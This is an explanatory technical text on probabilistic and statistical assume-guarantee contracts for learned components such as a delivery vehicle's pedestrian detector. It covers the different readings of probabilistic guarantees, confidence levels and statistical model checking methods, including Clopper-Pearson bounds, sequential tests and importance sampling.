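# Probabilistic and statistical contracts for learned components

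## Contracts between modules and why learned modules need probabilities

In software and systems engineering, a contract states what a module assumes about its environment and what it guarantees when that assumption holds. The module may be a program, a sensor, a motor controller or a trained neural network. Its environment is everything it exchanges signals with, including other modules. Contracts matter most when different teams or firms build the parts of one system. Each supplier works to its own contract, and the integrator can use the contracts to check, before any part exists, whether the finished system will meet its requirements. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, regards them as the engineering equivalent of the legal agreements between firms in a supply chain.

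Contracts between modules grew out of program verification. In the late 1960s Floyd and Hoare attached logical conditions to the beginning and end of a program, so that one could prove that the second condition follows from the first. Bertrand Meyer later built such conditions into the programming language Eiffel, and *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) set out a general version for the components of embedded systems, the computers inside cars, aircraft and other machines. In all this work a module either satisfies or violates its contract. Developers of learned modules can seldom guarantee anything with certainty, so engineers have written contracts for them that include probabilities.

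### Satisfaction, refinement and composition

Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) illustrates contracts with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it to another Paris address within four hours. The client's duties are the assumption and the courier's duty is the guarantee. If the client brings an 8-kilogram parcel, the courier has no obligation, so even delivering it nine hours later would not violate the contract. Meyer applies the same division to software, where a violated assumption is a bug in the calling program and a violated guarantee is a bug in the called routine.

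For calculation, Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a paper on a software tool that computes with contracts, use sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of the quantities that matter: for the courier, a single delivery with its weight, size, payment and times. A module $M$ is the set of all behaviours it can produce. The assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ are sets of behaviours too. The module satisfies the contract $(A, G)$ when

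$$M \cap A \subseteq G,$$

which means that every behaviour of the module that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. One late parcel of 4 kilograms is enough to show that the courier does not satisfy the contract. A thousand late parcels of 8 kilograms show nothing of the kind.

Behaviours outside $A$ never count against the module, so adding all of them to $G$ does not change the contract's meaning. Writing $\neg A$ for the set of behaviours outside $A$, the contract with $G \cup \neg A$ in place of $G$ is called the saturated form. The next two definitions, stated as in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), assume that every contract is saturated.

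A contract $(A_2, G_2)$ refines $(A_1, G_1)$, and can replace it, when $A_2 \supseteq A_1$ and $G_2 \subseteq G_1$, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Suppose the courier firm passes the parcel to a subcontractor who accepts up to 10 kilograms and delivers within three hours. The client, who has read only the original terms, loses nothing. A subcontractor with a 3-kilogram limit or a six-hour deadline would fail some clients who had met the original terms. Meyer imposes the same rule on software that inherits a task from other software.

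Composition derives a contract for connected modules from the contracts of the modules. Suppose the courier now takes the parcel only as far as a railway station. If the sender hands it over by ten in the morning, the courier brings it to the station by two. A rail company promises delivery in Marseille by eight in the evening for any parcel that reaches the station by three. Their combined contract is simpler and guarantees that a parcel handed over by ten will be in Marseille by eight. It omits the rail company's assumption about when the parcel reaches the station, because the courier's guarantee satisfies that assumption. Any assumption that the courier's guarantee does not satisfy would remain, so if the railway took only parcels under 3 kilograms, the sender would have to respect that limit.

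In symbols, the composed contract has the guarantee $G_1 \cap G_2$ and the assumption

$$(A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2).$$

The first part contains the behaviours in which both assumptions hold. The second part contains those in which some module breaks its own guarantee. Allowing these is harmless, because modules that satisfy their contracts never produce them, and it lets us drop the rail company's assumption. Suppose that the first assumption and the first guarantee together imply the second assumption, $A_1 \cap G_1 \subseteq A_2$. If both guarantees hold in a behaviour in $A_1$, then it also lies in $A_2$, so the first part contains it. If some guarantee fails, the second part contains it. So the composed system needs nothing from its surroundings beyond $A_1$.

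Incer and colleagues call the odd part the failure terms. Their tool uses these terms to simplify the combined assumption, then discards them. It also rejects some combinations, such as two modules that feed each other when each module's assumption depends on what the other sends, because each promise would then depend on the other.

### Why a learned component does not fit

Everything above requires an exact guarantee and a way to show that all of the module's behaviours satisfy it. Both are hard to provide for a learned component, a module whose behaviour comes from training on data.

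A camera system might be required to detect every pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be. They cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part and that examples must supply the rest. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and finds that "person" would match the engineers' intent better. The dictionary definition would leave out someone in a wheelchair or a child sitting on the kerb, but "person" is no easier to define in terms of pixels.

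Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification covers every case of some kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set is a finite list in which dangerous cases may be rare and which may not resemble the road the car will drive on. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) does describe the training images as an implicit specification, though one without mathematical precision. The difference matters in practice because ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes complete specifications. Salay and Czarnecki scored the software methods that the standard recommends, giving more weight to strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, the weighted share of methods that remain usable is 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification but a model that nobody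 can interpret, as with most neural networks, the share is 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing.

Engineers can avoid part of the specification problem by specifying less. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with AI components, describes writing a formal specification for perception as "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and instead requires that the whole vehicle not hit anything. A perception contract, as Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) explain in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applies to the perception module itself. It assigns to each true state of the vehicle a set of estimates that the module may output. The controller must keep the vehicle safe whichever estimate in the set it receives, and the module must never output an estimate outside the set. Engineers need to specify only how far off an estimate of distance may be, without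 defining a lane marking or a pedestrian. This seems a good way to decide what to guarantee, at least for quantities such as distance that have a true value to compare with.

The second condition is still a claim about every image the camera could deliver, and it cannot be proved. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, and a colour camera with a million pixels has $256^{3{,}000{,}000}$ possible grids, a number with more than seven million digits. Nearly all of them are noise, and, as *CAMUS* (2019) points out, nobody can describe which ones make sense, so a theorem cannot specify the set of real street scenes it should cover. The image also has no label giving the number of pedestrians, so a proof has nothing to compare the output against. *CAMUS* addresses this by making a simulator part of the problem. The simulator places the pedestrian, so the right answer is known, but the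 resulting proof holds only for the simulator's pedestrians.

Most existing proofs about neural networks concern robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the output. Robustness is easy to state exactly, but *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that it is not the only property that matters. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) goes further by guaranteeing bounds on the states that a camera-driven controller can reach when the objects in its images shift within limits. Its test cases are CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, simulated toy problems of balancing or swinging a few rods, which are much simpler than driving on a street at dusk.

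What remains is to run the component and watch. Miao and colleagues learned the link between estimates and true states from data, and used it at run time to make a simulated car act on the riskiest state compatible with what its camera system reported. They tried this in 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected car had violated its safety requirement, with varied weather and roads. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them. For the other 12 they suspect that the learned link did not cover what the perception module really did, which is a failure of the condition that nobody could prove. (The 45 scenarios were ones that had already gone wrong, so 12 in 45 says little about how often the car would fail on an ordinary drive.)

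Narrowing the assumption of a classical contract can make its guarantee true, but the contract may then be useless. For example, a pedestrian detector is guaranteed to find every pedestrian if the assumption covers only the images in which it does so, but no other module and no driver can tell whether that assumption holds. Narrowing the assumption works well for conventional sensors. In the emergency-braking example in *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), the radar has a guaranteed accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser has one if there is no rain or snow in the air. Anyone can check width and weather. The third sensor, a camera that relies on a learned model, has no guarantee, though its designers expect it to work well in practice.

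Suppose a detector misses somebody in one street crossing out of 200. It breaks its contract just as a detector that misses everybody does, because satisfaction is defined as set inclusion, which has no degrees. The failure terms were harmless because modules that satisfy their contracts never produce such behaviours, but this detector sometimes does. The classical composition rules therefore support no conclusion about the vehicle, even though it is better with this detector than with none.

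Probabilities let a contract distinguish modules that fail rarely from modules that fail often. Instead of requiring that a module never violate its guarantee, the contract states a failure probability, the probability of a violation in a stated unit such as one crossing. This is useful for conventional parts too. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, observe that designers who insist on meeting a requirement under every possible noise and fault tend to over-design. For learned components there is hardly any alternative, because tests only sample a module's behaviour, and samples can be used to estimate how often it fails but not to establish that it never does. The failure probability is meaningful only relative to an operating distribution, the probability distribution of situations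 that the system meets in use. It also comes with a confidence level, which accounts for the chance that the test results are misleading. In an example from Vin and colleagues, a regulator accordingly requires a car to keep its distance in a stated percentage of cases, with a stated confidence.

### A delivery vehicle at a junction

A small self-driving delivery vehicle has to cross junctions where people walk. It has three modules. A neural network detector reports where people are, a planner decides whether to go on or stop, and a brake controller carries out the stop. Each complete crossing, called an episode, lasts 30 seconds. The vehicle makes 10 decisions a second, so an episode has 300 time steps.

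| Module | Assumes | Guarantees throughout the crossing | Failure probability per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Adequate light, a clean camera | Reports everyone in or about to enter the vehicle's path, within a fixed position error | at most 0.005 |
| Planner | The detector's reports are right within that error | Orders a stop in good time whenever the path is not clear | at most 0.002 |
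| Brake controller | The order comes in good time; the road has normal grip | Stops the vehicle before it reaches the person | at most 0.001 |

If all three guarantees held without exception, composition would work as it did for the courier and the railway. The detector's guarantee would satisfy the planner's assumption, and the planner's guarantee would satisfy the first half of the brake controller's assumption. The only remaining assumptions would be the outside conditions on light, camera and grip, and as long as these held, the vehicle would never hit anyone at a junction.

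The allowed failure rates in the last column undermine this. The detector may break its guarantee in one crossing out of 200, the planner in one out of 500 and the brake controller in one out of 1,000. The planner and brake controller are conventional engineering, but their rates are still above zero because a planner can run out of computing time in a crowded scene and a valve can stick.

Vin and colleagues explain the drawbacks of testing only the finished vehicle. Any change to one part invalidates every test of the whole, and developers retrain neural networks often. With separate contracts, only the changed part needs new tests. A test that treats the vehicle as a single box also can't use a supplier's guarantee for a sensor.

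The integrator has three numbers from three teams, 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001, which add up to 0.008, or eight crossings in a thousand. The union bound allows this sum under certain conditions, but the table doesn't show whether they hold. The planner's 0.002 may or may not include crossings in which the detector has already failed. The brake team may have tested on dry roads in summer while the detector team collected its images in winter. One figure may be based on a hundred thousand test crossings and another on a few hundred. What can the integrator conclude about the vehicle from these numbers, and what else must the integrator know?

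## What a probabilistic guarantee says

The detector team guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.005 per crossing, provided that the light is adequate and the camera clean. Researchers have given such guarantees at least four meanings, and a detector can satisfy one and violate another. To compare them, we define a run as one complete crossing. Let $A$ be the event that the module's assumption holds during the run, and $G$ the event that its guarantee holds. The required probability of success is $p$, which is 0.995 for the detector.

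| Reading | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Implication | $P(\neg A \cup G) \ge p$ |
| Conditional | $P(G \mid A) \ge p$ |
| Threshold | if $P(A) \ge p_A$, then $P(G) \ge p_G$ |
| Chance constraint | $P(G_k) \ge p$ at every time step $k$ |

In the last row, $G_k$ is the event that the required condition holds at step $k$.

### Implication and conditional probability

The implication reading stays closest to the classical definition. A run passes if the assumption implies the guarantee, and the contract sets a minimum for the share of runs that pass. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, defined satisfaction this way, by limiting the probability of runs that meet the assumption but break the guarantee. Vin and colleagues use the same definition for systems with learned components. Their tool simulates runs, records each as a sequence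 of states, and checks the implication on each one.

Under the implication reading, as in the classical theory, a run in which the assumption fails satisfies the contract automatically. Suppose the assumption holds on 10% of runs and the guarantee fails on half of those. The module breaks its contract on 5% of all runs, so the implication reading gives 0.95. The conditional reading covers only the runs in which the assumption holds, and gives 0.5. The 0.95 therefore greatly overstates the module's reliability under the conditions it was built for.

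The two figures differ by a known factor:

$$P(A \cap \neg G) = P(A)\,P(\neg G \mid A).$$

The failure probability under the implication reading is the conditional failure probability multiplied by $P(A)$, the probability that the assumption holds. A conditional bound is therefore also an implication bound, but converting an implication bound to a conditional one requires dividing by $P(A)$. If the delivery vehicle works mostly at night and has adequate light on only 2% of its crossings, an implication bound of 0.005 allows the detector to miss somebody in a quarter of the well-lit crossings. If the light is never adequate, the implication holds with probability 1 even for a detector that is switched off, and the conditional probability is undefined because its denominator is zero.

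A supplier can therefore also improve an implication figure without changing the module, by adding conditions to the assumption. Runs that violate the assumption pass automatically, and each added condition can add runs to this group but never remove them.

For most purposes, engineers mean the conditional reading. The 2011 thesis *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* extends a logic for probabilistic systems with statements of the form "the probability of $\phi$ given $\psi$ is at most $a$". One of its examples is the probability that the dykes break, given that it rains heavily. Including dry days would make that figure misleadingly low. The implication reading still has a practical advantage for an integrator, because it covers all runs. The figures for a detector, a planner and a brake controller therefore share one denominator, provided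 that the teams used the same distribution of runs. Conditional figures would have three different denominators. The planner's, for instance, would leave out every crossing in which the detector's report was wrong.

### A threshold on the assumption

In the threshold reading, the assumption itself has a probability. *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues) defines a contract under which any system that contains the module and satisfies $A$ with probability at least $p_A$ must also satisfy $G$ with probability at least $p_G$.

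Their example is a controller that powers down a device. It should send a warning before the shutdown signal, but it omits the warning with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning, and 90% of the time without one. The assumption is that a warning comes before the shutdown signal, and the guarantee is that the device never fails. The assumption holds with probability 0.8, and the guarantee with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$.

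On the implication and conditional readings, the device scores 1 because it never fails after a warning. This score doesn't reflect that the device also usually works without one. With only that score and the controller's 0.8, an integrator could promise no more than 0.8 for the pair. A threshold contract with $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_G = 0.98$ includes the device's reliability without a warning, and the proof rule that Kwiatkowska and colleagues build on such contracts lets the integrator promise 0.98.

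The drawback is that the guarantee disappears when the assumption's probability falls below $p_A$. If the controller sent its warning with probability 0.79, the device would still succeed with probability 0.979, but the contract would guarantee nothing. Likewise, a contract with $p_A = 0.8$ requires nothing of the module in a system where the assumption holds on only 10% of runs.

### Probabilities at each time step

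Li and colleagues put the probability inside the guarantee. Their logic is built from chance constraints, which require a condition on the signals to hold with at least a given probability at a given time. Each chance constraint is either true or false, so a whole contract is again either satisfied or not, as in the courier example. In their introductory example, a room's temperature must be in a comfortable range with probability above 80% "at any time during a day".

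The phrase is easy to misread. It limits the chance of discomfort at three o'clock, and separately at four o'clock, but it does not limit the chance that the room becomes uncomfortable at some point in the day. Take a condition that holds with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps. The probability that it holds at all 100 steps can be anything from 0 to 0.99:

- Divide the runs into 100 equally likely groups, and let the runs in group $k$ fail at step $k$ and nowhere else. Every step then fails in 1% of runs, and every run fails once. The probability of a run without failure is 0.
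- Let the same 1% of runs fail at every step and the remaining runs never fail. The probability of a run without failure is 0.99, and it cannot be higher, because the first step alone already fails in 1% of runs.

If failures at different steps were independent, the probability of no failure in 100 steps would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The per-step figures do not determine which case applies. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) attributes the problem to the correlation of violations over time, which constraints at separate steps ignore. If a constraint holds with probability at least $s$ at each of $N$ steps, the best general lower bound on the probability that it holds for the whole mission is $1 - N + Ns$, which is 0 for the 100 steps. The delivery vehicle makes 300 decisions per crossing, so a brake controller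 that met its requirement with probability 0.999 at each step would be guaranteed to meet it throughout the crossing with a probability of only 0.7.

*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of constraint: an individual one covers a single condition at a single step, a stage-wise one covers all conditions at a single step, and a mission-wide one covers all conditions at all steps. Other papers call the stage-wise kind a "joint chance constraint", and some use that term for a constraint over all the steps in a controller's planning window, which is usually shorter than the mission. A reader of a contract that uses the term therefore has to check which steps it covers.

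Delahaye and Caillaud considered a related reading, which measures the share of visited states in which a module keeps its guarantee. It would be convenient for stating availability, but they rejected it because it does not compose. Two modules that each behave properly 90% of the time may do so at the same time only 80% of the time.

### Averages and single situations

Suppose that 5% of the vehicle's crossings are at dusk, in light that still counts as adequate. The detector never misses anyone by day, but at dusk it misses somebody in one crossing out of 10. Its average failure probability is $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$, exactly what the contract allows. For a person who walks home at dusk, the detector is much less reliable than this average.

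Hampus and Nyberg, in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, define contracts that exclude such averaging. They describe a module by the probabilities of its outputs for each possible input history $\theta$, and require

$$P(G \mid \theta) \ge p \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ that satisfies } A.$$

The conditional reading demands this only on average over those histories. The difference can change what an integrator may conclude, as the paper's example of two generators can show. The main generator supplies at least 1 kW for the first six hours with probability at least 0.7. A backup generator must first charge from it. If the main generator lasts at least three hours, the backup covers the two hours after the main output first drops with probability at least 0.8. The system must supply 1 kW for seven hours.

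If the 0.8 applies to every possible history of the main generator, it applies to those in which the main generator lasts six hours, so the system succeeds with probability at least $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. If the 0.8 is an average, it supports only 0.50. Suppose the main generator always lasts at least three hours and lasts six in 70% of runs. The backup may fail in 20% of all runs, and these may all be among the 70%, which leaves 50%. In the other runs, the main generator might stop after four hours, and then a backup that covers two more is not enough.

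Hampus and Nyberg require the system to have a probability above 0.45, which both figures meet. If the requirement were 0.52, only the guarantee for every history would be enough. Their checking algorithm uses averages to simplify the calculation, so it can return "unknown" for a correct design, but it never accepts an incorrect one.

Averaged guarantees can also break refinement. In the classical theory, a module that meets its guarantee under a broad assumption also meets it under a narrower one. But if the detector's buyer operates only at dusk, the conditional failure probability rises from 0.005 to 0.1, even though the buyer's assumption is strictly narrower. A bound that holds for every situation still holds under the narrower assumption.

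Requiring such bounds in every situation is too strict for most learned components. A typical trained detector network always gives the same output for the same images. If a "situation" means the complete sequence of images, the detector's failure probability in each situation is therefore 0 or 1. Guaranteeing a success probability of 0.995 in every such situation would then mean guaranteeing no failures, which nobody could prove. The requirement makes sense only if situations are described more coarsely, such as dusk with one person at 20 metres, so that the images can still vary randomly within each situation. How coarsely to describe them is a judgement, and any choice leaves some averaging over the different cases within each situation.

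A contract can at least prevent good performance on one task from hiding bad performance on another. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) deals with teams of agents that learn by trial and error. Its contracts list events and set a separate minimum probability for each, and a team has to meet every minimum.

### Choices that have no probability

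So far every run has come from some distribution, but often the modeller has no distribution for part of what happens, such as the order in which a computer runs its tasks, the requests a user makes, or the side from which a person steps into the road. Computer scientists call such choices nondeterministic, to distinguish them from random ones. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use models that include both. In each state, one of the available transitions is chosen without any stated probability, and the next state is then drawn from that transition's distribution.

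A scheduler, also called an adversary or a strategy, is a rule that makes all the open choices on the basis of the history so far. Once a scheduler is fixed, every event has a probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues require the bound to hold for all of them:

$$P_\sigma(G) \ge p \quad \text{for every scheduler } \sigma.$$

A guarantee over all schedulers is stronger than a guarantee over one distribution. Suppose low sun blinds the vehicle's camera on the left side in one crossing out of 100 and on the right side in one out of 1,000, never on both at once. The detector misses a person only on the blinded side, and one person approaches in each crossing. If 10% of people come from the left, regardless of the sun, the failure probability is $0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0019$, which is below the detector's limit of 0.005. A scheduler that always sends the person from the left raises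 it to 0.01, and one that chooses the side after observing the glare can raise it to 0.011. The detector therefore meets its contract for the known habits of pedestrians but not over all schedulers.

The right requirement depends on what the integrator knows. People do not choose their side to make a camera fail, so the 0.011 looks too pessimistic. But glare and walking direction may well be correlated, for example if commuters walk to a station on the same side as the morning sun, and a figure that treats them as independent would then be too low. An integrator with no data on people's habits can still use a bound over all schedulers.

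Delahaye and Caillaud handle open choices a little differently. They give probabilities to some of a module's inputs, leave the others free, and measure the set of random inputs for which the module behaves correctly whatever values the free inputs take. In the glare example, this set is the 98.9% of crossings without glare. They rejected the opposite rule, which would count a random input as a success if some choice of the free inputs kept the module within its guarantee. An engineer who reuses a module needs it to behave safely whatever the user asks of it, and the rejected rule would accept one that was safe only for a cooperative user.

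Open choices complicate the conditional reading most. Without them, one can divide the probability that the guarantee and the assumption both hold by the probability of the assumption. With them, the scheduler affects both probabilities, and the choices that make failure most likely overall may not make it most likely given the assumption. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* shows that the worst case is still computable. *noDice* (2026), a paper on programs that mix random and open choices, describes two general methods. One rebuilds the model so that the conditional probability becomes an ordinary one. The other finds the value by binary search, stopping when the error is small enough.

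### Failure probability, confidence and the operating distribution

The two percentages that the regulator sets in the example from Vin and colleagues, one for cases and one for confidence, concern different things. In their definition, a procedure tests a component and reports a lower bound $\hat p$ on its probability of success. The procedure is sound at confidence $c$ when

$$\Pr\big[\hat p \le P(\neg A \cup G)\big] \ge c.$$

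The inner probability $P$ is over runs of the system, and the outer probability is over repetitions of the whole test campaign, any of which may by chance contain too few difficult runs. If many teams tested the same component with the same procedure, at least a share $c$ of them would report a true bound. The bound from one finished campaign is either true or false, and $c$ is a property of the procedure that produced it.

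In their braking example, the authors take it that full braking slows the car by a given amount with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence. The 1% is about brakes and the 0.1% is about testers. More testing can raise the confidence or bring the reported bound closer to the truth, but it leaves the brakes as they are. The comfortable room of Li and colleagues shows how easily the terms merge, since they write "confidence level" for the 80%, which is a probability about the temperature and involves no tests. (A formal proof needs neither number. Vin and colleagues' tool assigns a contract with a valid proof the probability 1, whatever the distribution and the confidence.)

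The success probability and the confidence level both refer to an operating distribution. Delahaye and Caillaud write this distribution into the contract, so that a customer can tell a supplier how the random inputs will behave and ask for a component that succeeds on 90% of runs. Vin and colleagues specify it with a program that generates simulated scenes, and note that their guarantees are sound only for the simulated system. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the sampled runs are unrepresentative of the stated distribution. Even at 99.9%, it does not account for differences between the simulated road and the real one.

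Probabilities can also describe two different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose glare blinds the camera in one crossing out of 100, and the engineers consider it 1% likely that the released version contains a software fault that makes the detector fail on every crossing. Each contributes a failure probability of 0.01 for the next crossing. Over 100 crossings, however, the glare causes about one failure, while the fault causes either 100 or none. Philosophers and engineers call the uncertainty about glare aleatory, because it comes from chance in the world, and the uncertainty about the fault epistemic, because it comes from not knowing whether the fault is there. One test crossing would almost settle whether the software has the fault, but testing does not change how often glare occurs.

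A probability in a contract may come from a proof, a test or an assumption, and the figure alone doesn't show which. When neither a proof nor a test is practical, Vin and colleagues let a user assume that a contract holds with a stated probability and confidence, and their 99% for the brakes is such an assumption. The calculation then treats the assumed figure as if a sound procedure had produced it. Their tool prints a tree of the tests, proofs and assumptions used to reach the final number, and the integrator needs that tree as much as the number.

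## Estimating from tests whether a component meets its contract

The detector team can support its figure of 0.005 by running many crossings and counting those in which the detector breaks its guarantee. When the runs come from an executable model, such as a driving simulator, computer scientists call the method statistical model checking. It works as follows:

1. Draw a crossing at random from the operating distribution and run it to the end.
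2. Check the record of the run and decide whether the contract held.
3. Repeat this $n$ times, and calculate from the number of violations a bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level.

Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking* that the system only has to be executable. The method therefore works for a neural network that nobody can interpret, and the number of runs does not depend on the size of the network or the simulator.

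Step 2 requires a contract that can be checked on a finite run. A contract for a crossing of 300 time steps meets this requirement, but a guarantee about unlimited operation does not. Step 1 requires a probability for everything that can vary, and Legay and Delahaye warn against applying the method to models that leave some choices without probabilities. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) tested their methods on such models in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* by letting the simulator choose uniformly at random. The resulting estimate applies to only one scheduler, or rule for making the choices, and may be far from the worst case.

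Under the conditional reading of the contract, the team also has to discard every crossing in poor light. If only 2% of crossings have adequate light, about 200 of 10,000 simulated crossings remain for the estimate.

### From a count to a bound

Suppose the runs are independent and all have the same failure probability. Hoeffding's inequality, which for probabilities goes back to a 1959 result by Okamoto, gives the number of runs after which the observed failure rate lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with confidence $1-\delta$:

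$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this comes to 18,445 runs, whatever the true rate is. An error of 0.01 is too large for the detector team, who have to show a failure probability of at most 0.005. They need only an upper bound, so they can replace the 2 in the formula with 1, but they would still need 59,915 crossings without a failure.

A more direct calculation requires far fewer. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, the team can therefore report the bound

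$$\bar p = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. So 3,000 clean runs support a failure probability of at most about 0.001, and 598 are enough for 0.005. Hoeffding's formula needs a hundred times as many because it has to cover failure rates near one half, where counts vary most from one campaign to the next.

Clopper and Pearson's method extends this to campaigns with failures. After $x$ failures in $n$ runs, the one-sided upper bound is the value $\bar p$ at which a result this good or better would have probability $\delta$:

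$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

With $x=0$ this reduces to the formula for clean runs. For 3,000 crossings at 95% confidence, the bounds are:

| Failures in 3,000 crossings | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 0.0027 | 0.0048 |
| 9 | 0.0030 | 0.0052 |

The detector passes with up to eight failures, a failure rate little more than half what the contract allows. A detector with a true failure probability of 0.002 would pass about 85% of such campaigns, but one with 0.004, which also meets the contract, would pass only about 15%. Engineers who want to show that a component meets its limit therefore need either many runs or a component that fails much less often than the limit allows.

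Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson over Hoeffding for estimating probabilities. For an error of 0.01, it needs at most 9,701 runs where Hoeffding needs 18,445, and fewer if the failure rate is close to 0 or 1. They also warn against the textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation. After a campaign without failures, that estimate is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and suggests a perfect detector. Some better approximations reach the stated confidence only on average over all possible failure probabilities, and fall short for some of them. Clopper-Pearson reaches it for every failure probability, but with longer intervals or more samples. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) examines this tradeoff. Clopper-Pearson seems worth using for a safety contract, since nobody knows beforehand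 whether the true failure probability is one for which the approximations fall short.

### Stopping early

Deciding on 3,000 crossings in advance can be wasteful, because if the first ten all fail, the other 2,990 are unnecessary. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons proposed checking probabilistic properties with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which determines after each run whether to stop.

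The user picks two failure probabilities with a gap between them, for instance 0.002 for a good detector and 0.005 for a bad one. Younes and Simmons call the gap the indifference region, because a detector between the two values may get either verdict. After $m$ runs with $x$ failures, the test computes how much more likely this result is for the bad detector than for the good one:

$$R = \frac{0.005^{x}\;0.995^{\,m-x}}{0.002^{x}\;0.998^{\,m-x}}.$$

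Let $\alpha$ be the tolerated probability of rejecting a good detector and $\beta$ the tolerated probability of accepting a bad one. The test rejects when $R \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$, accepts when $R \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise continues with another run. With both error probabilities at 0.05, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Each failure multiplies $R$ by 2.5, and each clean run reduces it by about 0.3%. A detector with no failures therefore passes after 979 runs. Each failure postpones acceptance by about 305 runs, and four failures at the start lead to rejection. A good detector needs roughly 2,300 runs on average, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error probabilities needs about 4,100.

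Wald's thresholds are approximate, so the error probabilities can slightly exceed those the user requests. In an example from Legay and Delahaye, the user requests 0.2 and 0.1, but the guaranteed upper bounds are 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, the error rates stayed below 0.175 and 0.082.

The saving depends on thresholds designed for repeated checking. If a team instead calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound after every crossing and stops as soon as it falls to 0.005, the result is unsound. Each bound is sound for a number of runs fixed in advance, but repeated checking gives the component many chances to pass by luck. A detector whose failure probability is just above 0.005 has a 5% chance of passing after 598 runs without a failure. With one failure it can still pass after about 950 runs, with two after about 1,260, and so on. The probability that it passes at some point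 in the first 3,000 runs is about 15%, three times the 5% the team will report. Budde and colleagues show that this procedure is unsound, and their survey suggests that the mistake is common. Of ten statistical model checking tools that choose the number of runs themselves, only two did so by a provably sound method.

Retraining creates the same problem on a larger scale. If a team tests 20 versions of a detector, all slightly too unreliable, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 0.64. Reporting 95% confidence for the version that passed would then be misleading, even though every calculation was correct.

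Teams that want to look at their results as they come in can use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each run. With the stated probability, all of these intervals contain the true value. A team can therefore stop testing at any time, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same runs. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues compare the two kinds of interval over 100,000 draws, counting how often each has been wrong at least once so far. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences to decide, during sampling, how many samples to draw when certifying the robustness of neural networks.

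Fleet operators often have only a fixed set of recorded crossings. They can still calculate a bound, but *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems* explains that only those who can generate new runs have full control over the probability of a wrong answer.

### Rare failures and importance sampling

Suppose that low sun blinds the camera in one crossing out of 1,000, that the detector then misses somebody 10% of the time, and that it never fails otherwise. The failure probability is 0.0001, and 2,000 ordinary simulated crossings would probably contain no failure at all. Importance sampling makes the rare condition common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If the simulator draws crossing $z$ with probability $g(z)$ when its real probability is $f(z)$, the estimate is

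$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(z_i)}{g(z_i)}\,X_i,$$

where $X_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. With glare in 99% of the simulated crossings, each failure in glare has a weight of about 0.001. A campaign of 2,000 crossings yields about 198 failures, and the estimate comes out close to 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would need some two million crossings to observe that many.

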